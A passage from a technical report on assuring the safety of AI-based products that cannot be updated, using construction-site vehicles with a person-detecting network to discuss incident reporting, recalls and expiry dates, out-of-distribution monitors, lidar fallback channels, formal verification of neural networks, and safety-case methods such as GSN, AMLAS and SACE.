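American vehicle law also relies heavily on slow sources. Large manufacturers send the road safety agency NHTSA regular summaries of injury claims, complaints and warranty repairs, under rules that predate most connected cars. The deadlines below start when the manufacturer learns of the event or, for a vehicle, when it decides that the vehicle has a safety defect.

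| Rule | What to report | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident | 15 days, or 10 after a death |
| FDA device reporting | Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | 30 days, or 5 working days if the risk demands urgent action |
| US vehicle safety law | Safety defect | 5 working days |

A manufacturer that never hears about an injury doesn't miss the deadline for reporting it, so compliance with reporting rules is weak evidence that an unconnected product is safe.

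Rules for automated road vehicles are more demanding. *The Operation Phase as the Currently Underestimated Phase* (2023) reports that the EU's implementing act and Germany's rules for highly automated vehicles call for continuous field surveillance, management of critical faults and software updates during operation. A garage could install the updates, but a car that never received any would be unlikely to comply. These rules do not apply to the site vehicles because they do not drive on public roads.

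*Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Perren, Balcombe and colleagues, 2022), a report for the UK's Department for Transport, proposes that the manufacturer and the operator share the monitoring of driverless pods and shuttles that travel at up to 20 mph. The manufacturer's safety case would specify what to monitor, and the operator would set out its own share of the monitoring in a second safety case specific to the deployment. Injuries, and any event showing that a safety case no longer holds, would have to be reported to the regulator immediately. Other data would go into periodic reports that show trends. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has since provided for the regulation of automated vehicles in use in Great Britain. The proposed division of monitoring would also suit the site vehicles, since the site's operator is present every day and the manufacturer is not.

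### Substitutes for telemetry

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends collecting information from outside the system's own monitoring, including feedback from operators and other people affected, and records of maintenance and failures. The manufacturer of an unconnected product could build its field monitoring process from these sources, although some require relaxing the strict definition, because a log that a technician copies and sends to the manufacturer is a slow form of telemetry.

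At the earlier reporting rate of 1 in 20, the rise in night work would add only a few reports a year, which would be hard to interpret. If customers reported half of all dangerous failures, the number of reports would rise from 10 a year to about 45, and the manufacturer would notice within months. Perren and colleagues point out that British construction fleets already have schemes for reporting collisions and near misses, such as Construction Logistics and Community Safety. The manufacturer could require buyers to join a similar scheme as a condition of sale, although drivers still could not report near misses they did not notice.

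Inspecting old vehicles is a good way to find ageing cameras. If 5% of the fleet had a damaged camera, a random sample of 59 vehicles would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Vehicles that customers return aren't a random sample, because most have broken down, so the manufacturer should also borrow or buy some that still work. It could test each camera and its network on the same scene and compare the results with those at release.

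A log of detections omits the people the network missed, so the vehicle could save a short recording whenever the driver brakes hard while the network detects nobody. This would capture some of the misses that the driver corrected. If drivers brake hard in half of the fleet's 20 dangerous failures a year, the fleet will produce 10 useful recordings. But if each vehicle also saves one irrelevant recording a week for 50 weeks, the fleet will produce 500,000 irrelevant ones. A larger detection network at the manufacturer's laboratory could search all the recordings for people. Perren and colleagues recommend additional ways of detecting incidents, because a vehicle's own event recording has limits.

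**Sampling.** After release, the manufacturer could run another million-hour trial like the earlier one with 500 vehicles. Suppose it raises the alarm after four or more dangerous failures. At the accepted rate of one per million hours, the chance of a false alarm is only 2%. At 4.5 times that rate, the chance of an alarm is about 67%. A sample is a moderately good check on the failure rate and a much better one on the share of night work, since every hour provides information about that share.

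A recall requires an up-to-date list of owners, which is hard to keep when customers resell vehicles. The manufacturer could record the buyer of each vehicle and require dealers to report resales. Even then, some owners will not respond to a recall notice.

An expiry date could prevent a vehicle from starting after two years unless a technician renews its authorisation. The manufacturer could then again withdraw a product without a connection, by telling technicians to stop renewing it. The expiry would have to disable the whole vehicle, because switching off only the network would put a driver who has come to rely on the automatic brake in more danger. Renewal would take 5,000 service visits a year for the fleet, and customers would lose the use of a vehicle whenever a visit was late.

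*R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, applies expiry to evidence as well. It includes a register of how long each piece of evidence remains valid, although its time limits are only illustrative. For the site vehicles, results from photographs of current work clothing might be valid for three years, and results for the braking system for ten. The manufacturer could repeat the first test without access to the vehicles, by running new photographs through its own copy of the network. A technician would then renew the authorisation based on these test results rather than from habit.

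Reflective ponchos cause four dangerous failures a year. The table compares how far each way of withdrawing the product would reduce these failures over the fleet's remaining seven years. Its figures are based on the assumptions that a recall reaches 70% of vehicles at a steady pace over one year, and that expiry dates are spread evenly over the two years after the problem is discovered.

| Response | Further failures expected |
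|---|---|
| None | 28 |
| Warning that half the sites follow | 14 |
| Recall | about 10 |
| No renewal after expiry | 4 |
| Recall and no renewal | about 2 |

With both measures, the number of failures is close to the single one expected with a prompt update. But customers would lose their vehicles, whereas an update would let them keep working. A manufacturer might therefore hesitate to withdraw a fleet on evidence that would easily justify an update.

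The manufacturer of an unconnected product can probably satisfy Clause 13 and the AI Act with a well-organised combination of these sources. It would have to plan most of this combination before release, because it cannot later add counters, storage or an expiry date to vehicles that accept no updates.

### The case for leaving out the connection

Manufacturers also have safety reasons for not connecting a product, because an update can break something that worked. In October 2021, Tesla released a new version of its driver assistance software that could cause false collision warnings and unexpected emergency braking. The company recalled 11,704 cars, although it corrected them over the same connection within days. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in little more than an hour, but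 many of the computers could no longer start properly to receive the correction and needed repair by hand.

A connection also lets attackers reach a vehicle remotely. In 2015, two security researchers used a Jeep's mobile data link to interfere with its transmission and brakes. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles and sent owners the repair on USB drives. An attacker with physical access can still tamper with unconnected vehicles, but usually only one at a time.

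An attack on the whole fleet could do much more harm than faulty updates. Suppose the site vehicles received monthly updates for ten years, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising the dangerous failure rate tenfold, and the manufacturer reversed any such mistake within a week. The 120 updates would add about 0.4 expected failures, compared with the 27 that a prompt update would prevent in the poncho example alone. On average over the year, about 2,280 of the 10,000 vehicles are running at any moment, and each meets a person about once every ten hours. If an attacker disabled every network, roughly 230 people an hour would depend entirely on the driver to stop. The probability of such an attack is hard to estimate, so a manufacturer cannot easily weigh this risk against the benefits of prompt repairs.

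Privacy is a reason not to send data out. Reuters reported in 2023 that Tesla employees had shared with one another images recorded by customers' cars. The site vehicles film people at work all day, and an employer or manufacturer could use the recordings to monitor individual workers. Sending only totals, such as hours of night work, would avoid most of this problem, but engineers could not see what a person the system missed looked like.

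A fixed configuration is also easier to certify, since an unmodified model needs no new approval under ISO/PAS 8800. *R-BED* makes the more general point that each intervention, even an added human review, is a new claim about how the system behaves and needs its own evidence. However, the conditions around a fixed configuration can still change.

Most of these arguments apply to only one direction of communication. Faulty updates and most remote attacks need a path into the vehicle, while the threat to privacy comes from data that leaves it. A manufacturer worried about attackers could therefore install a one-way outward link, like the data diodes in nuclear plants, and use it to send counts but no images. The manufacturer would learn about a rise in night work within days and could warn customers or start a recall. The arguments for a fixed and isolated model do not alone justify giving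 up all information about its use.

### Models that nobody can recall

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the downloaded copies. Users can also remove any expiry date and retrain the model to undo its safeguards. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss language models in August 2025, it acknowledged in the model card that it would be unable to add further safeguards or revoke access if attackers modified the models to cause harm.

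OpenAI therefore tried the attack itself before release, training the larger model to be as capable as possible in dangerous areas of biology and in cybersecurity. OpenAI reported that the modified model did not reach the level it classifies as "High" capability in either area. The test is a sensible substitute for later correction because it covers what others could turn the model into as well as the model as released. However, OpenAI used the training methods available in 2025, and someone could apply better ones to the same weights years later. The developer can repeat the test as methods improve, but if the result is worse, it can only warn people.

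## On-board checks, fallbacks and formal proof

Service visits, recalls and expiry dates all rely on people outside the product. The manufacturer of the site vehicles can also build in protection that works without them, but must finish it before release. An *on-board monitor* is a check that runs inside the product and judges the model's inputs or outputs without outside contact. It might warn that an image looks unlike the training photographs, or measure the distance to an obstacle and brake regardless of the network's output. The manufacturer could also try to prove mathematically that the network behaves correctly.

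### Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

Monitors for conventional software use rules to detect events such as crashes and transient hardware errors. A neural network's mistakes seldom produce such clear signs. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) point out in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* that networks can give wrong answers with high confidence.

*Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection* looks for inputs that differ from the training data. A detector of this kind computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold. The simplest score, one of three that Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) tested in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, uses the network's own confidence. A classifier produces a number vⱼ for each class j, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

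P(class j) = e^(vⱼ) / Σ e^(vᵢ)

The anomaly score is 1 minus the largest softmax probability. Suppose a network that distinguishes people, vehicles and materials outputs 4, 1 and 0 for an ordinary worker. The largest probability is 0.94, so the score is 0.06. For an odd-looking object, the network outputs 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, so the largest probability is 0.40 and the score is 0.60. With a threshold of 0.3, the monitor accepts the worker and rejects the object.

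Other detectors examine the network's *features*, the internal numbers from which it derives its answer. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from the training average, relative to their usual variation. Suppose that among training examples of people, one feature averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and another averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the two are uncorrelated, an input with features 6 and 2.5 has a squared distance of (1/1)² + (0.5/0.1)² = 26. The second feature contributes 25 of this because it hardly varies among the training examples.

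Density methods instead estimate how common similar inputs were in training. Scholz and colleagues tried two distance methods and two density methods on a small network that estimates the angle of an electric motor's rotor from currents and voltages. They disturbed the inputs in several ways and tuned a threshold for each combination of method and disturbance. No method detected every type of disturbance. Some of the undetected disturbances did little harm, but for changes in sensor gain, noise and load, even the best method fell short of the target.

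A network can also process the same image many times, with different parts of the network randomly switched off each time, and the spread of its answers indicates its uncertainty. Mohseni and colleagues cite a version for a driving network that needs 128 passes per image. At 10 images a second, that is 1,280 passes a second, which may be too many for a small on-board chip. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) found that very few papers report running times and even fewer consider the worst case.

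### What recent detectors catch

Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, score each object that a detector has drawn a box around. On one driving data set, a single threshold meant to reject 5% of familiar objects rejected none in some groups of boxes and 36.6% in others. They instead compare each box only with familiar boxes that are similar in size and match it in whether they touch the edge of the image. This kept the share of familiar objects rejected between 2.6% and 5.8% in every group.

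At a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, the method accepted between 14% and 44% of unfamiliar objects, depending on the data sets. Its AUROC, which measures how well its score separates familiar from unfamiliar objects, was between 0.91 and 0.98. A detector with a high AUROC can therefore still miss many unfamiliar objects at the threshold a product uses.

The method can score only objects that the detector has already boxed. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) criticises the standard benchmark for this task because it does not penalise detectors for ignoring unknown objects. For the site vehicles, the main danger is that the detector ignores a person. If the network overlooks a man in a reflective poncho, the monitor has no box to score.

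Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor to predict whether YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, had missed anyone in an image. They labelled the training images according to whether YOLOv8 had found everybody in them. The monitor compares YOLOv8's features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and treats disagreement as a warning. They set the monitor's threshold to reject 5% of the images in which YOLOv8 had found everybody, then left it unchanged for all further tests.

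| Share of people found | All images | Images the new monitor accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 64.3% | 84.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Average of six unusual domains, such as cartoons and bad weather | 29.1% | 34.2% |

Three standard OOD detectors reached only 65.1% to 65.5% on the ordinary photographs, hardly better than the figure of about 64.3% from rejecting images at random. This is probably because most missed people appear in photographs that are not unusual. For example, the site vehicles' network misses 1 in 20 crouching people, and its training set may well contain plenty of them. On sketches, which are unusual, two of the standard detectors did better than the new monitor.

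The new monitor is a clear improvement, but YOLOv8 still missed more than 15% of the people in the ordinary images the monitor accepted. The monitor also has to run DINO on every image, which adds a delay that Zimmermann and colleagues leave for future work.

Unfamiliar inputs can also be harmless. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should work equally well under black ceilings, but a monitor may raise an alarm there. The response to an alarm matters too. The site vehicle would brake, whereas the input check in SMIRK, an experimental pedestrian braking system, can block braking.

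### 360 false alarms an hour

The site vehicle's camera takes 10 images a second. If a monitor wrongly rejects 1% of them, it raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average, or 360 an hour, and no customer would accept a vehicle that stopped each time.

The monitor could wait for several alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, k successive images would all raise one an expected 36,000 × 0.01ᵏ times per hour. The last column shows how far the vehicle travels at 2 m/s while the monitor collects those images.

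| Alarms needed in a row | False alarms | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 an hour | 0.2 m |
| 2 | 3.6 an hour | 0.4 m |
| 3 | 1 in 28 hours | 0.6 m |
| 4 | 1 in 2,800 hours | 0.8 m |

These distances apply if the monitor rejects every image of the unfamiliar object. If it instead has a 70% chance of rejecting each image, again independently, three rejections in a row take 6.4 images on average, and the vehicle travels about 1.3 m before it starts to brake. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for learned controllers, advises developers to decide whether good ranking, few false alarms or a fast response matters most, instead of relying on AUROC alone.

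However, a puddle that looks odd in one image will probably look odd in the next. If each false alarm lasted a full second, the 360 rejected images would form 36 runs of ten, and waiting for three rejections in a row would not prevent any of these false alarms. The manufacturer therefore needs to test the combined rule on continuous recordings from real sites.

Even one false alarm in 28 hours may be too many, because genuine alarms are rare. The earlier log of 10,000 hours suggested a 0.3% chance per hour of meeting a condition that testers had never recorded. In 1,000 hours, a vehicle would meet about three such conditions and have about 36 false alarms. If the monitor caught two of the three, only 1 alarm in 19 would be genuine, and a driver who had to confirm each restart might soon do so without looking.

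A graded response would make false alarms less disruptive. The National Academies recommend that an uncertain system move more cautiously while gathering more sensor data, as when a car slows down and moves closer to an object it cannot identify. The site vehicle could slow to a crawl after two alarms and stop after three.

The threshold has to last for ten years. If scratches on the lens raised the false alarm rate from 1% to 5% of images, runs of three false alarms would become 125 times as frequent, at 4.5 an hour. A manufacturer could send a new threshold to connected vehicles, but the site vehicles would need a technician to replace the lens cover. Until then, the driver would have good reason to disable the monitor.

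### Learning to recognise what nobody has shown

The National Academies call it paradoxical to collect novel inputs to train a detector for them. Developers who have such inputs will usually want to train the main network on them, and then the inputs are no longer novel. They can hold some back for testing, but they still have to choose which ones.

A developer can set a monitor's threshold in two ways, and each leaves something unknown. If the developer sets it to reject 1% of familiar images, the false alarm rate will hold as long as images in service resemble the test images, but the developer won't know how many unfamiliar inputs the monitor will catch. Lee and colleagues offer a guarantee of this kind. If the developer instead sets the threshold to catch 95% of the held-back examples, that rate applies only to new inputs that resemble those examples. The National Academies note that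 nobody can test this resemblance before deployment.

The choice of unfamiliar test data can completely change how well a detector appears to work. Henriksson and colleagues applied the ODIN detector to four image classifiers and used random noise as one of the unfamiliar data sets. The AUROC was 0.998 with one classifier but 0.055 with another, which means that with the second classifier the detector nearly always rated noise as more familiar than real photographs. The second classifier's AUROC on images of house numbers was 0.88, so a developer who had tested only with house numbers would have missed the problem.

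Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that better scores cannot fully solve this, because a classifier learns only what separates its own classes. They trained a network on aircraft, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, because the network gave them much the same features as cats. The site vehicle's network might similarly give a man in a poncho much the same features as a tarpaulin.

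Li and colleagues also trained a classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage that no real developer would have. On difficult data sets, even this classifier could not fully separate the two groups. Where the features did contain the information needed to separate them, which features were most useful depended on the unfamiliar data. Choosing features to detect one unfamiliar data set made others harder to detect.

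Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, investigate the limits mathematically. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given more and more familiar examples, approaches the best possible performance for every kind of unfamiliar data under consideration. This is difficult because the same training data can precede futures that call for different detectors. For example, in one possible future every shapeless grey object on a site is a tarpaulin, while in another, half of them are people under a new kind of rain cover. The training photographs are the same in both cases, so the algorithm produces the same detector.

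Fang and colleagues prove that detection of unfamiliar inputs is not learnable in general when those inputs can overlap with familiar ones. Even without overlap, detection is learnable for detectors built from fully connected networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera can produce only finitely many images, but there are probably far too many for this to help in practice. The theory is more encouraging when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

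Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that several negative results become positive under a weaker definition, non-uniform learnability. Roughly, the amount of data needed may then vary from case to case, and no single amount is enough for all of them. This weaker guarantee is of little use to a manufacturer that has to stop collecting photographs before it knows which case it faces.

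### A simple channel that can overrule the network

A monitor can prevent harm from unfamiliar images without recognising them. In a *doer/checker* architecture, a complex component proposes an action, and a simpler one blocks the action if it is unsafe. The *Simplex* architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a complex controller with a simple, verified one. The complex controller runs the machine only while the simple one could still bring it to safety. Hodge and colleagues describe a recent version for a learned controller, in which the switching logic calculates which states the system could soon reach and hands over to the simple controller if any are unsafe.

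The site vehicle could have a lidar that measures the distance to the nearest object in its path. The checker brakes when that distance falls to:

d = vρ + v² / 2b + m

At a speed v of 2 m/s, with a response time ρ of 0.3 s, a braking deceleration b of 2 m/s² and a safety margin m of 0.4 m, the checker brakes when an object is 2 m away. It treats an upright worker, a crouching worker and a jacket on a post alike, so it does not need to recognise people. It consists of a few lines of ordinary code, which engineers can inspect and test under IEC 61508.

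The drawback is that the vehicle also stops for the materials it has to collect. At 0.3 m/s, however, the same formula gives about 0.5 m, so the vehicle can get close to a stack of pipes at that speed. The network remains useful because it can trigger earlier braking for people and can detect somebody beside the path who is about to step into it.

Checks on outputs can be even simpler when physical laws limit what is possible. The network that Scholz and colleagues tested outputs the sine and cosine of the rotor's angle, whose squares must add up to 1. If it outputs 0.6 and 0.3, the squares add up to 0.45, so the output must be wrong. Their test motor runs at up to 6,000 revolutions a minute, or 36,000 degrees a second. At an assumed 10,000 readings a second, the rotor can turn at most 3.6 degrees between readings, and a checker can reject any larger jump. A person detector's outputs have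 no comparable limits, because it is always possible that nobody is there.

### When both channels fail together

Separately designed networks may all have trouble detecting crouching people, and channels with different sensors can share a weakness too. Suppose the network misses 1.5 people in 1,000 and the lidar channel misses 1 in 1,000. If the misses were independent, both channels would miss about 1.5 people in a million.

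But if 1% of encounters take place in thick dust, where each channel misses 10% of people, both miss the same person in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of encounters, or 1 in 10,000. That is ten times the site vehicles' limit, although the average miss rates are unchanged. Radar would be a better second channel alongside the camera, because dust affects it much less.

Channels can also share a power supply or a mounting bracket, and engineers can look for these shared parts with established methods for hardware faults. Shared information is easier to overlook. A checker that compares the vehicle's planned path with the network's list of detected people would approve a path through anyone missing from the list. An OOD detector that reads the network's features has a similar weakness, since it cannot use information the network has discarded. Zimmermann and colleagues reduce this dependence by adding a second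 vision model.

Two channels may even depend on the same wrong assumption about the site. Designers who did not think of people lying down might mount the lidar 40 cm above the ground, too high to detect them. They might also leave such people out of the training photographs, and the network would then probably miss them too.

### Systems that cannot simply stop

A *safe state* is a condition in which a system can remain without unreasonable risk. For the site vehicle this is usually a standstill, although it must not roll down a slope or stop with a heavy load hanging over a walkway. In some systems the safe state has nothing to do with movement. For example, a satellite that discards cloudy images could keep every image when the classification is uncertain, though this would use some transmission capacity.

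An aircraft cannot stop in mid-flight, so its fallback must be able to fly it. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which backs up its main flight controller with a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. Likewise, if a patient depends on a pacemaker, its fallback must keep the heart beating.

The longer a fallback has to work, the more likely it is to fail. Suppose one fails at a constant rate of 1 in 10,000 per hour.

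| System | Time the fallback must work | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Site vehicle braking from 2 m/s | 1 second | 1 in 36 million |
| Aircraft diverting to an airport | 3 hours | 1 in 3,300 |
| Implant awaiting surgery | 2 weeks | 1 in 30 |

False alarms also do more harm. The site vehicle loses a few seconds, but an aircraft might have to do without its better controller for the rest of the flight, and an implant might have to do so until the patient reaches a clinic. The designers may therefore make the switch less sensitive, which lets through more of the network's real errors.

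### What the ACAS Xu proofs cover

A proof can cover every input within a specified range, including those that nobody would think of testing. The best-known example for neural networks is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An experimental version uses 45 small networks in place of a very large table of precomputed advice. Each network receives five numbers: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five options, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the system advises the one with the lowest score.

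In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used a tool called Reluplex to check ten properties of these networks. One property was that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They proved several of the properties for entire ranges of distances, angles and speeds, and found counterexamples to others. Engineers can now run similar checks with commercial software, as MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows.

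Each of these proofs covers only the network's advice at a single moment, so it does not show that two aircraft will never collide. A collision also depends on later advice, sensor errors, how the aircraft responds and what the other aircraft does. Some tools can analyse a network together with the machine it controls. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) mention one such tool, CORA, which can check whether a car keeps a safe distance over some period. Such a proof also needs a mathematical model of the car and its surroundings, and may not hold for the real car if that model is inaccurate.

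### How the tools work, and on how large a network

Most current tools calculate bounds on what a network can output. A common building block is the *ReLU*, a unit that passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Consider a toy network with one input x between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x)

The task is to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so a simple calculation shows only that y is at most 2, which is inconclusive. The tool then splits the range. For x between 0 and 0.5, the terms are at most 0.5 and 1, so y is at most 1.5. For x between 0.5 and 1, they are at most 1 and 0.5, which gives the same limit and completes the proof. (In fact, y is always exactly 1.)

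Halving the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs produces 2⁵ = 32 cases, but doing the same for every pixel in a 100 × 100 image would produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. For larger networks, tools such as PyRAT therefore split the problem by whether individual ReLUs are active, and use graphics processors to calculate bounds quickly.

In July 2026, Ladner and colleagues compared 13 tools for verifying neural networks on 3,618 problems, each consisting of a network, a property to prove or disprove, and a time limit. Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN came first. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, came second. The table shows the range of network sizes.

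| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| CIFAR-100, classifying tiny photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Tiny ImageNet, classifying small photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| VGG16, classifying larger photographs | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The competition set 186 ACAS Xu problems, with an average time limit of just under two minutes, and 18 VGG16 problems, with an average limit of 20 minutes. Difficulty depends on the property being proved as well as the size of the network. A property that allows only very small changes to each pixel can be easier to prove for a large network than a demanding property is for a small one.

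Verification tools can have bugs, as the heavy penalty for wrong answers suggests, so a safety case that relies on one needs evidence that the tool is correct. Rounding can also cause errors, because many tools' proofs apply to exact arithmetic, while chips round their results. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules for 2026 because, under the old tolerances, a proof of a property and a counterexample to it could in principle both be accepted. The manufacturer of the site vehicles would need to verify the quantised network that runs on the vehicle's chip. It would have to do this only once, because the weights never change, whereas a manufacturer of connected vehicles would have to repeat the proof after every retraining.

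### Why "detects every person" cannot be checked

A formal property must state exactly which inputs it covers and which outputs are allowed. This is easy for ACAS Xu because its inputs are physical quantities, such as distance. The site vehicle's network receives pixels, and nobody has a formula that picks out exactly the images that contain a person. Anyone who had one could use it to detect people and would not need the network. The National Academies raise the same problem for cars in images.

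Researchers usually prove *local robustness* instead. They take one photograph x, allow every pixel to change by up to a small amount ε, and prove that the answer stays the same:

if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, the network still reports a person

If ε is 2 brightness levels on a scale of 0 to 255, each pixel can take up to five values, so a photograph with 10,000 pixels has up to 5¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variants. A proof covers all of them, but they look practically identical to a person. If a crouching man in a dark jacket shifts slightly, a pixel at the edge of the jacket may change from 40 to 200. That is far more than ε allows, so a proof for the man in one spot does not cover the same man one step to the left.

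One of the competition's benchmarks comes closer to a meaningful description. In it, one network takes a distance and a few random numbers and generates a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network processes the image, and the tools verify the two as one network. A similar generator could produce images of crouching people for the site vehicles, and a proof would then cover every image it can produce. But this generator would also learn from photographs, so it might never produce an image of a person in a reflective poncho.

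### Inputs that nobody foresaw

These measures make different assumptions about inputs that their designers did not foresee, and the results for the reflective poncho depend heavily on those assumptions. Without any new measure, the poncho would cause 28 dangerous failures in the fleet's remaining seven years. The last column assumes that the OOD detector catches half of these cases in time and that the lidar channel misses 1 person in 1,000, whether or not the person is wearing a poncho.

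| Measure | What it assumes about an unforeseen input | Failures left out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| OOD detector | It differs from the training data in ways that the score measures | 14 |
| Lidar channel that can brake | The sensor can still measure it, and stopping is still safe | about 0.03 |
| Proof of local robustness | It differs only minutely from a photograph that the proof covers | 28 |

The lidar channel is the most worthwhile option for a vehicle that can stop, because its designers have to anticipate the least about people. They still have to account for dust, steep ramps and people lying on the ground, but engineers can name and measure these physical conditions, unlike a pattern of light and shade that confuses one particular network.

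Formal proof is also more useful for the lidar channel than for the network. The requirement that the vehicle brake whenever the measured distance is at most d refers only to speed and distance, so a tool can check the code against it. The proof would hold for every combination of speed and distance and for any object in front of the vehicle, provided the lidar measured the distance correctly.

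## Safety cases for a model that cannot be corrected

By release, the manufacturer of the site vehicles may have test results, a lidar channel, a proof about braking distances and a list of excluded conditions. A safety case has to connect these into one argument that the vehicles are safe enough to sell. This argument has to hold for ten years, whereas the manufacturer of a connected product can revise its safety case whenever it learns something.

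### Claims, argument and evidence

A safety case contains claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. It also contains context and assumptions, which limit what it shows. *Context* defines the terms and states where a claim applies. An *assumption* is something the argument relies on without showing that it is true.

Suppose the claim is that the network misses at most 1 person in 100,000, and the evidence is 300,000 staged encounters without a miss. The evidence supports the claim only if the staged encounters resemble those on real sites. Writing that condition down as an assumption lets a reviewer challenge it.

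*Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN) is a standard way of drawing such arguments. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its main elements. The examples below are for the site vehicles.

| Element | Shape | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The network detects enough crouching people |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue separately for daylight, floodlight and rain |
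| Solution (evidence) | Circle | Results of the staged encounters |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | The operational design domain |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | Customers keep the floodlights working |
| Justification | Oval marked J | Why these three conditions are enough |

Solid-headed arrows point from a goal to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows point to its context. A diamond under a goal shows that its support is still missing. Engineers can reuse a diagram as a *pattern*, with placeholders in curly brackets for the details of each product. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous.

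### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building the safety case of a machine learning component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Each of its six stages produces evidence and a completed GSN pattern. Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a car that has to recognise stop signs.

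1. **Scoping.** Engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements the component must meet. In the example, it must detect and locate a stop sign in 95% of the images taken within 80 m of it.
2. **Requirements.** They translate these into measures suitable for a neural network. The example uses mean average precision, a score that reflects missed signs, false detections and the placement of boxes. It must be at least 0.90 across listed levels of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign.
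3. **Data.** The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The team prepares separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. **Learning.** Developers train several candidate models, choose one and record the reasons for their decisions.
5. **Verification.** The chosen model faces data that played no part in its development. This set deliberately contains many difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog.
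6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model on its final hardware, repeat the tests there and record what they have assumed about its use.

The stages are iterative, so the team may go back to collect more data if verification fails. The first five stages suit an unconnected component well because they end before release.

The sixth is harder to complete. In the 2025 version, it includes a claim that a process will manage any false assumptions throughout the component's life. Paterson and colleagues list the monitoring this requires among their open questions. They also describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose deployment revealed a hazard that the design analysis had missed. The system could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the diseased tissue. This discovery prompted a review of the hazard analysis, and such a review is possible only if somebody reports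 the problem.

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* has already been applied to products that are difficult to patch. It lists a published safety case for a satellite-based wildfire detector, which the company Craft Prospect developed for a simulated mission.

### Outside the intended domain

A companion method covers the whole machine. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, start from the claim that a system is sufficiently safe "throughout its entire operational life". They divide this into safety inside the defined operating context and safety outside it. The second half needs evidence for three further claims:

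- The system recognises when it is leaving its domain.
- It has a strategy that keeps the risk as low as possible outside.
- It remains safe while crossing the boundary in either direction.

Recognising the boundary can be difficult. In one of SACE's examples, a farm robot is allowed to work in rain but not in snow, and rain can turn to sleet before it turns to snow. A sensor may also measure a condition only indirectly, as when a car estimates the intensity of rain from its automatic wipers. The designers should therefore leave a margin. If the site vehicles need 50 lux of light, and their sensor might read 20% too high after ten years, the vehicles should not operate when the sensor reads below 60 lux. A manufacturer that could still update the vehicles could start with a smaller margin and enlarge it as the sensors aged.

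The best strategy outside the domain depends on the machine. A satellite that loses contact with the ground can turn its solar panels to the sun, point its antenna at the earth and listen for commands. Handing over to a person is often too slow. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers who took over an automated car needed around 35 seconds to steer it steadily. A site vehicle travelling at 2 m/s would cover 70 m in that time, so it should stop by itself.

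SACE's top claim covers the system's whole life, but its activities end at deployment, and a separate process is supposed to manage safety after that. Little of that process exists for an unconnected product. Recognising the boundary of the operating domain also does not help when conditions change within it, such as when workers switch from stacking pallets to laying pipes.

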